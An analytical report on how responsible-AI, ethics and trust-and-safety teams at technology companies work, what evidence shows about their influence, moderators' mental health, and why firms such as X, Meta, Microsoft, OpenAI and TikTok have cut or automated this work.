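Sociologists use "decoupling" to mean a gap between an organisation's stated policy, its daily practice and the results. The idea came partly from research on schools. A head teacher can announce a new way of teaching but isn't in every classroom to see whether teachers use it, and the school may avoid measuring whether pupils learn more.

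Suppose the photo app's owner announces that every image tool must go through a fairness review. One team skips the review because its launch is on Tuesday, so its practice doesn't match the policy. Another team completes the review, records that its filter lightens dark skin, and launches the filter unchanged. The second team has followed the policy, but its users get the same filter they would have got without the review.

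Decoupling differs from "ethics washing", in which a company exaggerates its concern for ethics to protect its reputation, because managers can sincerely support a review policy and still promote the people who launch products fastest. Others in the company may then barely notice the ethics team, however hard it works. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are too few to support a general claim, but product managers are the people such teams most need to reach.

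Some companies had already begun to close the gap between policy and practice. A small minority of interviewees described compulsory impact assessments at the start of a project, which sent sensitive products to a committee for approval. They mostly liked the system. They didn't expect a form alone to fix a product, but it alerted experts who could. Deng and colleagues found that compulsory checklists and internal audits have since become more common. These make it harder for a team to skip a review, but the second photo app team did carry out a review. Staff fear that reviews, like documentation, can become box-ticking when time is short.

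Competition may have the same effect. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that ethical oversight can keep its formal place in a company but lose influence over decisions as rivals speed up. The comparison relies on public statements, governance documents and reports of disputes, which can't show what people said in a launch meeting or why an executive rejected advice. Competition is a plausible cause, but OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that it doesn't always prevail.

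### What people in the industry believed

Incentives only partly explain why safety and ethics staff have limited influence. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people who worked on ethics at companies with more than 1,000 employees and offices in California. It identifies three beliefs that shaped what these people could propose.

One limit is a belief in meritocracy, the idea that success reflects ability. A company that thinks it has hired the cleverest engineers may also trust them with ethical questions, and dismiss politicians and other critics who don't understand the technology. Engineers often know best whether a feared harm is technically possible, but not necessarily how a harassed teenager or a rejected job applicant would experience it. The same belief encourages companies to blame an individual's poor judgement when something goes wrong,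 even if the company's targets made the mistake likely.

Another limit is technological solutionism, the belief that social problems have technical fixes. It leads companies to look for a checklist or piece of software that will let a team consider ethics finished. These tools are useful, but they can steer people away from asking whether the product should exist. Twitter, by contrast, let users choose how their pictures looked instead of continuing to adjust its cropping model. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees also described problems that were best solved without AI.

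Metcalf and colleagues call the third belief market fundamentalism. Its adherents think that the market rewards the best products, so an ethical practice has to pay for itself. Some interviewees regarded making money for shareholders as an ethical duty in its own right. One executive worried that following rules its rivals ignored would put a company at a disadvantage. This worry has some merit, because if a careful company delays a product and a careless one sells the same thing, users may suffer the harm anyway while the careful company loses business. The argument is much weaker when the precaution costs little or when customers would pay for it.

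Small risks can also become routine. Metcalf and colleagues draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. NASA's engineers and managers had followed their procedures but had gradually come to treat signs of danger as acceptable. In a technology company, a launch that goes well despite a warning can make the next warning easier to dismiss, even if the first launch went well only by luck.

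These beliefs are hard to separate from the incentives that accompany them. An executive who says that the market won't allow a delay may believe it, or may find it convenient to say. Some attitudes have changed since 2019. Deng and colleagues found that developers in early studies often hadn't thought of fairness as relevant to their work, whereas those in recent studies usually recognised that it was. But people can accept that something matters and still give other things priority. Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, interviewed nine people who build, manage or govern AI systems, and they described pressure to put speed and efficiency before ethical reflection. Nine interviews can't show how common this is, but their accounts are consistent with the much larger review.

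### Volunteers, and people who can't refuse

In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Eleven volunteered for responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Most said their employers acted only when journalists or regulators forced them to. Some staff took advantage of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

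In several cases, volunteers found possible bias in a model that was about to go into use, and the company then created a full-time team. But volunteers had trouble getting credit for this work in their performance reviews, and some risked their promotion prospects. Their seniority could also affect whether anyone listened to them. One data scientist who volunteered said that more senior people made the decisions and didn't welcome scrutiny.

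The sample was small and the interviewees recommended one another, so the proportion of volunteers across the industry may have been quite different. More recent studies describe dedicated jobs, which suggests that the proportion has fallen. But Deng and colleagues found that the new jobs are often insecure and that companies still assign far more people to building AI than to checking it.

Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups said that people at many levels of a company should be able to veto an AI system, and that the veto should be final. A final veto would protect staff from pressure before a launch, but it would also let one mistaken person end a useful project, which is a reason to give the veto to a committee or allow an appeal.

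Companies need engineers to write their code, but an engineer can't always stop a product by refusing to work on it. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) gathered ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees who work in software. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist. Personal insecurity and their employers' incentives limited what these people felt able to do, and even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns. An engineer with savings and other job offers can refuse an assignment more safely than one who supports a family on a single salary. One person's refusal may also achieve little if a manager can give the task to someone else.

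### The cost of objecting

When a company has no reliable process for stopping a flawed product, the person who finds the flaw has to decide whether to start a conflict over it. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had started the AI ethics work at his company and then left it. He expected to be the one who noticed a serious problem just before or after a launch, and to have to become a whistleblower without any protection. He also thought companies were asking fairly junior people to tell a team to cancel its product.

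Several interviewees said that speaking up was riskier for people from marginalised groups. A Black woman whom Ali and colleagues call Ayesha said that the most committed people in the field were often those who had faced discrimination. They may notice more problems and feel a stronger duty to raise them, so they would take the risk more often even if managers treated everyone alike. Ayesha also met hostility that she felt she had to answer diplomatically, and some of it reminded her of racist and misogynistic internet forums. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, the Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020. These accounts come from a small number of people, and the study didn't compare promotions or dismissals across demographic groups, so it can't show how much greater the risk is.

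The work can also wear people out. Deng and colleagues link burnout to understaffed teams, in which people take on tasks well beyond their formal roles. Someone who is refused the same fix before every launch may develop moral fatigue, growing tired of objecting and starting to let problems pass. In several studies, staff said that they couldn't do the work to their own standards, or that colleagues had chosen projects with more resources. A few of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees described stress, and some had left their organisations within about a year of the interviews. People in technology change jobs often, so stress may not be why they left. When such staff leave, the company loses their knowledge of which problems it has already tried to fix.

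### Moderators' mental health

Contractors have even less influence over their working conditions. Deng and colleagues found that people who label data for AI systems often work to tight deadlines through an outside firm, and have few ways to tell the AI team that its instructions are biased. Content moderators often work for similar firms, and many also see disturbing material every day.

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) measured moderators' mental health in two groups. The first was 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, who answered questionnaires. They spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material, and about two-thirds reviewed material showing physical or sexual abuse of children. The second was 19 moderators in the Seattle area, whom the researchers compared with 26 people who labelled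 data or provided technical support. Trained interviewers also assessed everyone in Seattle, and repeated the assessment three months later. Microsoft paid for the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

| Result | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire suggests post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
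| Questionnaire suggests depression | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| Interviewer found current PTSD | No interview | 1 person | Nobody |
| Interviewer found a current mood disorder | No interview | 3 people | Nobody |
| Interviewer found past major depression | No interview | 11 people | 7 people |

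Five of the 19 American moderators scored above the questionnaire's threshold for PTSD, but interviewers found that only one of them currently had the disorder. Such questionnaires identify people who may be ill, and a fuller assessment can rule many of them out. Nobody interviewed the international moderators, so their figure of 25.9% probably overstates how many had PTSD.

Interviewers rated the American moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe than the comparison group's, although the average was low. Gauthier and colleagues calculate that moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, based on three cases among moderators and none in the comparison group. If the job made no difference, all three cases among the 45 people would be moderators about 7% of the time. Three months later, the two groups no longer differed clearly on depression or mood disorders.

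The study can't show that moderation caused the illness reported in it, because nobody assessed the moderators before they started the job. Some of the 11 who had been depressed in the past may have been depressed before they became moderators. The researchers collected their data between June 2021 and August 2024, partly during the pandemic, when many participants were working at home. The comparison group, technical support staff, may also have had stressful jobs because they deal with frustrated customers, which would make moderation look less harmful than it is.

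Moderators who saw their workplace as less supportive tended to be more depressed, both in the US and abroad. Depression can itself make a workplace seem unsupportive, so better management might help less than this correlation suggests. Negative thoughts predicted symptoms most strongly, but a questionnaire about thoughts such as "I am a failure" is close to a measure of depression itself.

The number of hours moderators spent on distressing material each day didn't clearly predict their symptoms. This doesn't justify employers assigning more hours, because the study had little data on longer exposure. Most participants spent about four hours a day or less on such material, possibly because their employers already limited it. Earlier surveys by another team, led by Spence, found more distress among moderators who saw disturbing material more often.

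## Do these teams change what companies release?

Safety and ethics staff have persuaded companies to change products, but they can rarely show how much harm the changes prevented. Suppose a reviewer at a photo app company gets it to block edits to people's clothing, and no nude images made with the app appear in the following year. The reviewer may have protected hundreds of people, or perhaps nobody would have misused the feature.

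Even the people who review products for ethical problems may not know whether their advice made a difference. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies. The interviewees could describe in detail how they found and measured problems, but many admitted that they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions.

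Comparing products that had a review with products that didn't could also mislead. If companies review their riskiest products, the reviewed products might cause six incidents per 100 launches and the others three, even if the reviews had halved the number from 12. The comparison can also make reviews look more effective than they are. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees could work only with product teams that welcomed them, and such teams may be more careful anyway. A company could avoid these biases by randomly choosing which medium-risk products get a full review, but outsiders can't correct for them because they don't have the launch records.

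It is hard to tell from staff cuts whether safety staff were preventing harm, because a company that cuts them often changes its rules, products or leadership at about the same time. If harm then rises, those changes may be the cause, rather than the loss of staff.

### Arguing from law, quality and crisis

Staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that they had more success when they presented an ethical concern as a problem the company already wanted to solve. Appeals to the law worked best. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer declares something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Some companies had set up teams to document their models or deliver adverts more fairly, because laws required it or soon might.

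Other evidence suggests that laws direct companies' attention. Deng and colleagues found four surveys of how practitioners rank the aims of responsible AI. Privacy, which was already subject to strong laws, came first in all four. The surveys differed on whether fairness and transparency ranked above aims such as safety. But these rankings are practitioners' opinions, and a company can care about privacy without improving a product.

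When teams argue from the law, other concerns get less attention. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had seen their teams move to compliance work, leaving few people to work on explaining models' decisions or giving users more control. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem posed no legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

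Staff also argue that an ethical product is a better one. A chatbot that invents facts or insults people will lose customers, so engineers have a commercial reason to fix it. This argument is weakest when a problem affects few people. If the photo app's portrait filter fails for 30% of users, the product team will probably see the effect on its targets. A share button that doesn't work with a screen reader might affect only 0.3% of users, although they can't use it at all. One engineer in the study wanted to promote local civic posts, but the product team resisted because this "little sliver of content" wouldn't help it meet its main goals.

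Staff can briefly gain unusual power when the company's reputation is threatened. During elections and public unrest, product teams were more willing to accept their advice. One engineer built a way to distinguish kinds of sensitive content for such periods, and it grew into a broader project. But crises also produce hasty fixes. Before public demonstrations of new products, one company introduced a list of blocked words that broke some of its other systems. Staff also already knew about some of the problems that made headlines after generative AI products launched, but hadn't been able to get them fixed in time.

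All this evidence comes from the staff's own accounts of their successes and failures. Nobody gave similar product teams different arguments and compared what they released, so some of the companies might have made the same changes without any persuasion.

### Quiet work inside existing processes

*Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work* (Wong, 2021) studies user-experience professionals, who design how people interact with a product. Wong interviewed some at large US technology companies and observed their professional meetups. These professionals were trying to establish that social values were part of their job, make those values matter to colleagues, and change how their companies worked. Wong calls their resistance "soft" because they used the industry's own language. For example, a designer who thinks disabled people deserve a usable product might describe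 them to managers as an untapped market.

Another quiet tactic is to add an ethics check to a process engineers already have to follow, such as a privacy review. At one company in Ahlawat and colleagues' study, the responsible AI review was voluntary at first, and staff had to chase product teams to take part. It later became compulsory with the support of senior managers. Staff at another company added a fairness measure to the system engineers use to compare versions of a product, so the result appeared beside the business figures. An interviewee there said it was harder to get anyone to act on the measure than to get it included.

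These tactics may achieve only small changes. *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (2024) suggests that designers should coordinate their efforts to achieve more, but accepts that bigger changes may have to come from senior managers. Publicity can make the work seem legitimate, but *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) warns that it can also attract surveillance or unwanted attention. Staff who keep quiet for this reason leave less evidence of what they achieved, so researchers may underestimate their influence.

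### Stories for indifferent engineers

Persuasion is harder when engineers don't believe that ethics has anything to do with their work. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a company that had templates, training and a helpful governance team. Data scientists largely ignored these resources. One team filled in its assessment after the fact, and only so that it could show clients it had complied. The researchers suspected that familiar news stories about racist or sexist algorithms had led people to think a project had no ethical risks if it didn't involve race or gender.

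They therefore built a system that uses a language model to write "sticky stories", short fictional accounts of how a person's own project could hurt someone. The stories had to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant. In one, software schedules lift repairs according to how often people use each lift. Only one employee, who is disabled, uses the accessible lift, so the software keeps postponing repairs until the lift breaks down with him inside.

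Nahar and colleagues tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom weren't already advocates of responsible AI. Each person looked for possible harms in their own project twice, considering a different kind of unfairness each time. They had no stories the first time. The second time, the researchers randomly assigned each person either sticky stories or ordinary ones of similar length that a language model had written from a single prompt.

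| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Participants who read sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as those who read ordinary ones, and found over four times as many new categories of harm. One participant who had dismissed responsible AI as irrelevant to code-writing software realised that his model might work less well on code from non-English speakers. The few participants who were already advocates did about equally well with either kind of story.

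Because the researchers assigned the stories at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than an interview study can provide. But listing more harms doesn't necessarily make a product safer. Participants may have spent some of the extra time reading, since they could ask for more stories, and a researcher was present throughout. Two months later, Nahar and colleagues asked 25 participants whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection and checking training data more carefully. The three who had read ordinary stories reported little action. People who had made changes may have been more willing to reply, and nobody checked their products.

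Memorable stories could also distort a team's priorities. A language model selected the most severe ones, and severe, surprising harms aren't necessarily likely. An engineer who has just read about a man trapped in a lift might spend a week preventing an unlikely harm and neglect a common but less dramatic fault. The stories are more useful for starting a list of risks than for ranking them.

### Changes that companies have made

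Accounts of the best-documented changes usually don't fully explain who brought them about. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2022) mentions a hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The case became public in 2018. An ethics team would want this outcome, but Amazon also had a business reason not to use software that rejected good candidates, and a company can carry out such a review without an ethics team.

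In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw software that claimed to infer people's emotions from their faces, along with features that guessed attributes such as age and gender. It closed both to new customers immediately and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that experts inside and outside the company had pointed to the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of inferring them reliably across different groups, and privacy concerns.

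Microsoft's responsible AI staff clearly played some part in the withdrawal of emotion recognition, because it accompanied a new version of the company's internal AI standard. However, outside researchers had criticised the technology for years, so it's hard to say whether the staff would have succeeded without them. Microsoft intended the withdrawal to be permanent, but it kept some facial analysis for accessibility, including in an app that describes the world to blind people.

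Most of the changes Facebook made around the November 2020 US election were temporary. The company had prepared emergency measures, which staff called "break glass" measures, to limit misinformation and incitement. It stopped recommending political groups. After the vote, it also gave more weight to a score for the quality of news publishers, so established outlets appeared more prominently. Some employees wanted to keep the news change, but executives said it had always been temporary, and Facebook reversed it in December.

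Frances Haugen, who had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, later accused the company of turning off its safety measures after the election. Facebook replied that it had kept the ones it needed until February 2021 and was still not recommending political groups that October. Her general point still holds, because staff had built tools that executives would use in an emergency but not all the time. But one argument for restraint was that a permanent quality score would have given one company a great deal of influence over which news organisations people read.

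Staff may also win part of an argument. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about a generative AI product whose ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused because it saw the feature as a selling point, but it accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the product. Outsiders would not see the rejected proposal or the concession. Twitter's decision to let users choose how their pictures looked is unusual because the company published its staff's audit as well as its response.

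### Recommendations that companies didn't follow

Public examples can make safety and ethics staff look more successful than they are, because companies have little reason to publicise the advice they reject. Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people involved in auditing algorithms, of whom 56 had taken part in an audit. About 80% of the auditors had made recommendations that the audited organisation didn't implement.

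The 80% is the share of auditors who had seen at least one recommendation rejected, not the share of recommendations that organisations rejected. If organisations accepted nine out of ten, an auditor who had made 15 would have about a 79% chance of seeing at least one rejected (1 − 0.9¹⁵). The figure shows that rejection is a common experience, but not how often it happens or whether the rejected advice was important or correct.

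The survey also provides little information about companies' own staff, because only 12 of the auditors had worked on internal audits. Others were contractors, or independent auditors with no contract with the organisation they examined. *Who Audits the Auditors?* notes that companies rarely publish internal audits or reveal whether they acted on them.

### Staffing and hate speech at X

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, now X, on 27 October 2022 looks like a natural experiment, an event that changes something researchers want to study without their arranging it. X's staffing figures come from *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which used its legal powers to make X supply them.

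| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators employed as contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) measured hate speech on X from January 2022 to June 2023. The researchers collected English posts containing slurs during random five-minute periods each day, then used software to remove those unlikely to be hateful. When they checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand, 91 were clearly harmful. The estimated average number of hateful posts per week rose about 50% after Musk bought the company, from 2,179 to 3,246, while posts in general rose 8%. Weekly likes on hateful posts rose 70%, which conflicts with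 X's claims that people were seeing less hate.

The main reason not to blame the staff cuts for the whole increase is that hate speech began to rise just before Musk took over, when the staff were still there. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected looser rules, because Musk had promised less moderation. A US election followed in November, and in April 2023 a beer company's advert featuring a transgender woman set off a large spike in abuse. Leaving out the worst week reduces the increase only slightly, to 44%, so the spike can't explain most of it.

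X also changed more than its staffing. It let banned users return without extra scrutiny, including 194 accounts, apparently in Australia, that Twitter had suspended for hateful conduct. In April 2023 it removed protections for transgender people from its hate speech policy. Julie Inman Grant, who heads eSafety, said that cutting staff while readmitting banned users had created a "bit of a perfect storm", according to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing. Her worry is reasonable, but because X did both at once, nobody can separate their effects.

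Response times depend more directly on staffing. Twitter's median response time to reports of hateful conduct rose from 10 to 12 hours for tweets and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. The delay matters more for direct messages, because Twitter had no software to detect hate in them and relied on users' reports. Staff cuts may not be the only cause. Daily reports in Australia rose by roughly a quarter, and if the same happened elsewhere, the remaining staff had more reports to handle.

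eSafety's figures also raise the possibility that there wasn't much enforcement to lose. Before the purchase, Twitter decided that only 0.86% of the hateful conduct reports it received in Australia described a violation. Afterwards the share was 0.75%, which the regulator didn't consider a significant difference. Twitter had no staff who worked only on hateful conduct, either before or after. The loss of engineers might do more damage than the loss of moderators, but it could take longer to appear, because detection software keeps working for a while after the people who maintain it have left.

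A better test would compare languages that lost many moderators with languages that lost few, but the published data don't allow this. X's figures imply that the number of moderators fell by about 8% in the Asia-Pacific region and 31% elsewhere. These regional figures don't show which languages lost moderators, because moderators in Manila may review posts from Chicago. Hickey and colleagues also studied only English. X's experience is consistent with the view that safety staff reduce hate speech, but it doesn't show that they do or how large any reduction is.

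### Do the teams mainly protect reputations?

Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing say that firms employ ethics staff mainly to look responsible, without changing their priorities. This can happen even when the staff are sincere. Ahlawat and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who argues that privacy professionals at technology companies work under such tight constraints that they end up serving the companies' interest in collecting data. An ethics team could likewise make a harmful product seem trustworthy while changing little about it.

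But companies can sincerely hold principles that their products don't follow. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. Many were strongly committed to the cause, but their professions shaped which problems they noticed and thought they should act on. For example, some software treats certain features of escort adverts as signs of trafficking, although the same features appear in adverts for consensual sex work. A detective might see the software as a way to find victims, while someone who supports survivors might see a risk of needless police surveillance. The study shows that people with good intentions can still fail to act on an ethical concern, though it doesn't show that large technology companies are equally sincere.

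Another reply to the critics is that even an empty promise can be useful, because staff can hold the company to it. If the photo app's owner has publicly promised to test its products on all skin tones, a reviewer who finds that the portrait filter lightens dark skin can ask why the company is about to break that promise, without having to argue that fairness matters. Researchers who study organisations have found that employees often win changes by tying them to their employer's official rules.

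If ethics teams existed only for show, companies would make changes mainly when the public was watching, and drop them afterwards. Facebook's news change fits that pattern fairly well. Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion recognition fits it less well, because the company gave up features that customers were using and didn't plan to restore them, though the decision also improved its image. The stricter filter on Microsoft's image generator is even harder to explain as public relations, since staff made the change before launch. But the public knows about the filter from Microsoft's own transparency report, where the company had an incentive to report successes.

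The idea that staff can hold a company to its promises also has mixed support. At companies with formal release procedures, some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees could require essential changes before a launch. But at a company whose well-defined AI ethics guidelines got the team into the discussion, an applied scientist recalled being told three months before a major launch that it didn't matter what the team found.

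A promise is even less reliable when the person who made it can freely abandon it. The day after buying Twitter, Musk said that a new content moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints" would meet before the company made any major content decisions or reinstated any accounts. Within a month, Twitter announced that it was letting banned users back. In December 2022 it dissolved its existing outside safety council, and it later told eSafety that it hadn't replaced the council with another advisory body.

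## Why have companies cut, moved or automated the work?

Musk's cuts at Twitter were unusually abrupt, but Meta had broken up an ethics team two months earlier, and Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok later made cuts too. The companies mostly said that they needed to save money, that they were reorganising, or that software could now do the job. Critics say the motive was also political, because executives had grown tired of complaints about censorship and saw an advantage in pleasing the people who complained.

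### The main cuts since 2022

| When | What the company cut | Its stated reason | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta's Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in new products | No detailed reason; Meta said it was still committed to the work | Other teams, where Meta expected most members to do similar jobs |
| From November 2022 | About half of Twitter's staff, including nearly a third of trust and safety | Losses of more than $4 million a day, according to Musk | Remaining staff, software and notes written by users |
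| March 2023 | Microsoft's ethics and society team | Part of 10,000 job cuts across the company | Product teams and the Office of Responsible AI |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people | A wish to integrate the work with other research | Other research teams |
| October 2024 to July 2026 | TikTok moderation and safety jobs in several countries | New technology and a simpler organisation | AI, other offices and outside firms |
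| February 2026 | OpenAI's mission alignment team, six or seven people | Routine reorganisation | Other teams |

By Blackwell's figures, trust and safety at Twitter lost a smaller share of its staff than the company as a whole. Safety staff elsewhere also lost their jobs while technology companies were cutting jobs generally, so a safety team could shrink without anyone having singled it out. Blackwell cites a count of nearly 760,000 layoffs at technology companies since March 2020, more than 660,000 of them after Musk offered to buy Twitter in April 2022. The monthly rate was about four times as high after the offer as before it.

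Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, doubts that money was ever that tight, because the same companies were spending so much on AI. But heavy spending on AI also gives a company a reason to save elsewhere, and a team that brings in no revenue is an obvious candidate for cuts.

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and the company laid them off in March 2023. In a leaked recording from the time of the reorganisation, a Microsoft vice-president told the team that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. Microsoft told critics that it had been adding responsible AI staff to its product teams and its central office for six years. Its later record partly supports this, since thousands of its AI products and features now go through some form of review each year.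 But the disbanded team had helped designers apply the company's principles while products were still being designed, and the number of reviews doesn't show whether anyone took over that work.

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both leaders left. In October 2024 it broke up AGI Readiness, another team with a long-term focus, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team, a smaller loss because that team mainly explained and promoted the company's mission. The team's leader became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

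Moving long-term researchers into other teams is riskier than moving product reviewers, because the researchers' work can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. A reviewer who joins a photo app's camera team can keep reviewing the camera, but someone studying how to control AI systems that don't yet exist may have to work to the new team's deadlines for the next model.

TikTok laid off hundreds of people in Malaysia in October 2024. In 2025 it put hundreds of British jobs at risk and set out to replace a team of about 150 in Berlin. In July 2026 it revealed plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, after several rounds of cuts in Singapore, according to *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter on misinformation from the Australian university RMIT. The company said it was adopting "the latest technological innovations" and might pass some work to other businesses.

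### AI that reviews posts

Companies have for years used software to find abuse, and they now want it to make more of the decisions that people used to make. In March 2026 Meta said it would soon rely less on the outside firms that supply its moderators, and more on AI systems that detect and remove posts, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported. Meta said it would keep some human reviewers, but it wanted AI for repetitive reviews of graphic material and for areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics.

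Suppose the photo app has a million flagged posts a month, a human review costs 40 cents and a model's review costs 4 cents. Switching to the model saves $360,000 a month. If the model is wrong 5% of the time and people are wrong 4% of the time, the company also makes 10,000 more mistakes, so it saves $36 for each extra mistake. A company that automates everything at once treats all these mistakes as equal, although saving $36 is a good trade for a deleted holiday picture that the owner can restore and a terrible one for a missed threat to a child.

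Models may make fewer mistakes than people, in which case the company saves money and enforces its rules better. Meta says that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes on average, which some of its employees dispute. Even if the figure is right, moderation could have become worse for some users. Suppose people made mistakes at the same rate in every language. If the AI made 20% fewer mistakes on posts in English, which accounted for 90% of decisions, and 50% more on posts in other languages, the total number of mistakes would still fall by 13%.

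Critics mainly expect models to misjudge context. RMIT mentions the difference between art and sexual content, and between news and violent propaganda. Two accounts might post the same photograph of a bombed street, one to report the attack and the other to celebrate it. A model that looks only at the picture can't tell the posts apart, but it might if it also read the captions and each account's earlier posts.

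Companies' own statistics don't establish how well automated moderation works. TikTok said in 2025 that automation made more than 85% of its removals, but a share like that can rise because the software makes more mistakes. Suppose software removes 85 bad posts and people remove 15. If the software then also deletes 15 harmless posts, its share of removals rises to 87%.

Replacing one automated system with another can also go wrong. In 2025 NBC found hundreds of posts an hour on X advertising child sexual abuse material, after X had stopped using an outside vendor that helped detect it. X said it would use its own technology. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), which recounts the episode, suggests that the replacement wasn't working very well. The posts may have had other causes too, but one would expect this kind of failure if a company dropped a working detector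 before its replacement was ready.

The best argument for automation is that it spares people from looking at horrifying material, though not everyone, because somebody has to test the AI. One man who trained models for Meta said he spent "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile", RMIT reports. Many of the people who no longer have to see such material also lose their income. Meta ended a large contract in February 2026, which put more than 1,000 data labellers in Kenya out of work. Their decisions had helped to train systems that require fewer labellers, and the new labelling jobs increasingly go to people with doctorates.

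### AI that reviews products

Meta has also automated part of its process for deciding whether a new feature is safe to release. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of risks to privacy and society. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of risks and the requirements it had to meet before launch. Previously, teams had needed approval from human reviewers.

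Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complicated problems. The documents showed it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

Such a system could solve the shortage of reviewers. Ten reviewers who can each examine 25 changes a year can cover 250, so at a company that makes 2,000 significant changes a year, most get no specialist review. If software handles 90% of them, the reviewers can examine the remaining 200. Engineers also get an answer the same day, so they have less reason to avoid asking.

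If Meta's software wrongly classes as low-risk 1% of the 1,800 changes it approves each year, 18 risky features will reach users without a specialist having seen them. Like Microsoft's review software, it depends on what the product team tells it. An engineer who adds a tool for changing the colour of a shirt may truthfully answer that it isn't meant for sexual images, without considering that a user could ask for a skin-coloured shirt to make someone look naked.

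Zvika Krieger, who directed Meta's Responsible Innovation team until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. A former Meta executive expected that faster launches with less scrutiny would create more risk. Both predicted errors but had no measurements of them. Meta said it audits the automated decisions, so it could test the prediction by having specialists review a random sample of approved features without telling them what the software decided.

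In July 2026 Meta withdrew an AI feature three days after launching it. The feature let people create and alter images of any adult with a public Facebook or Instagram account by tagging the person's username. RMIT reports that Meta admitted it had "missed the mark". The objection to the feature was fairly obvious, and a reviewer who had dealt with fake nude images would probably have raised it. This doesn't show that automated review was to blame, since human reviewers approve bad features too.

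### Political pressure and Meta's new rules

Complaints that platforms censor conservatives led to government action well before 2025. In 2020, after Twitter attached a fact check to one of his posts, President Trump ordered federal agencies to review the platforms' restrictions on speech. When Republicans took control of the House in 2023, a committee began demanding documents from companies and researchers. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied disinformation, lost its funding and leaders under pressure from investigations and lawsuits, then wound down.

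On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users write corrective notes, as X does. It loosened its hate speech rules so that users could call gay and transgender people mentally ill. Its software would search for serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, but the company would mostly wait for users to report milder ones. It also said it would move trust and safety teams from California to Texas, where Mark Zuckerberg thought people would worry less about staff bias.

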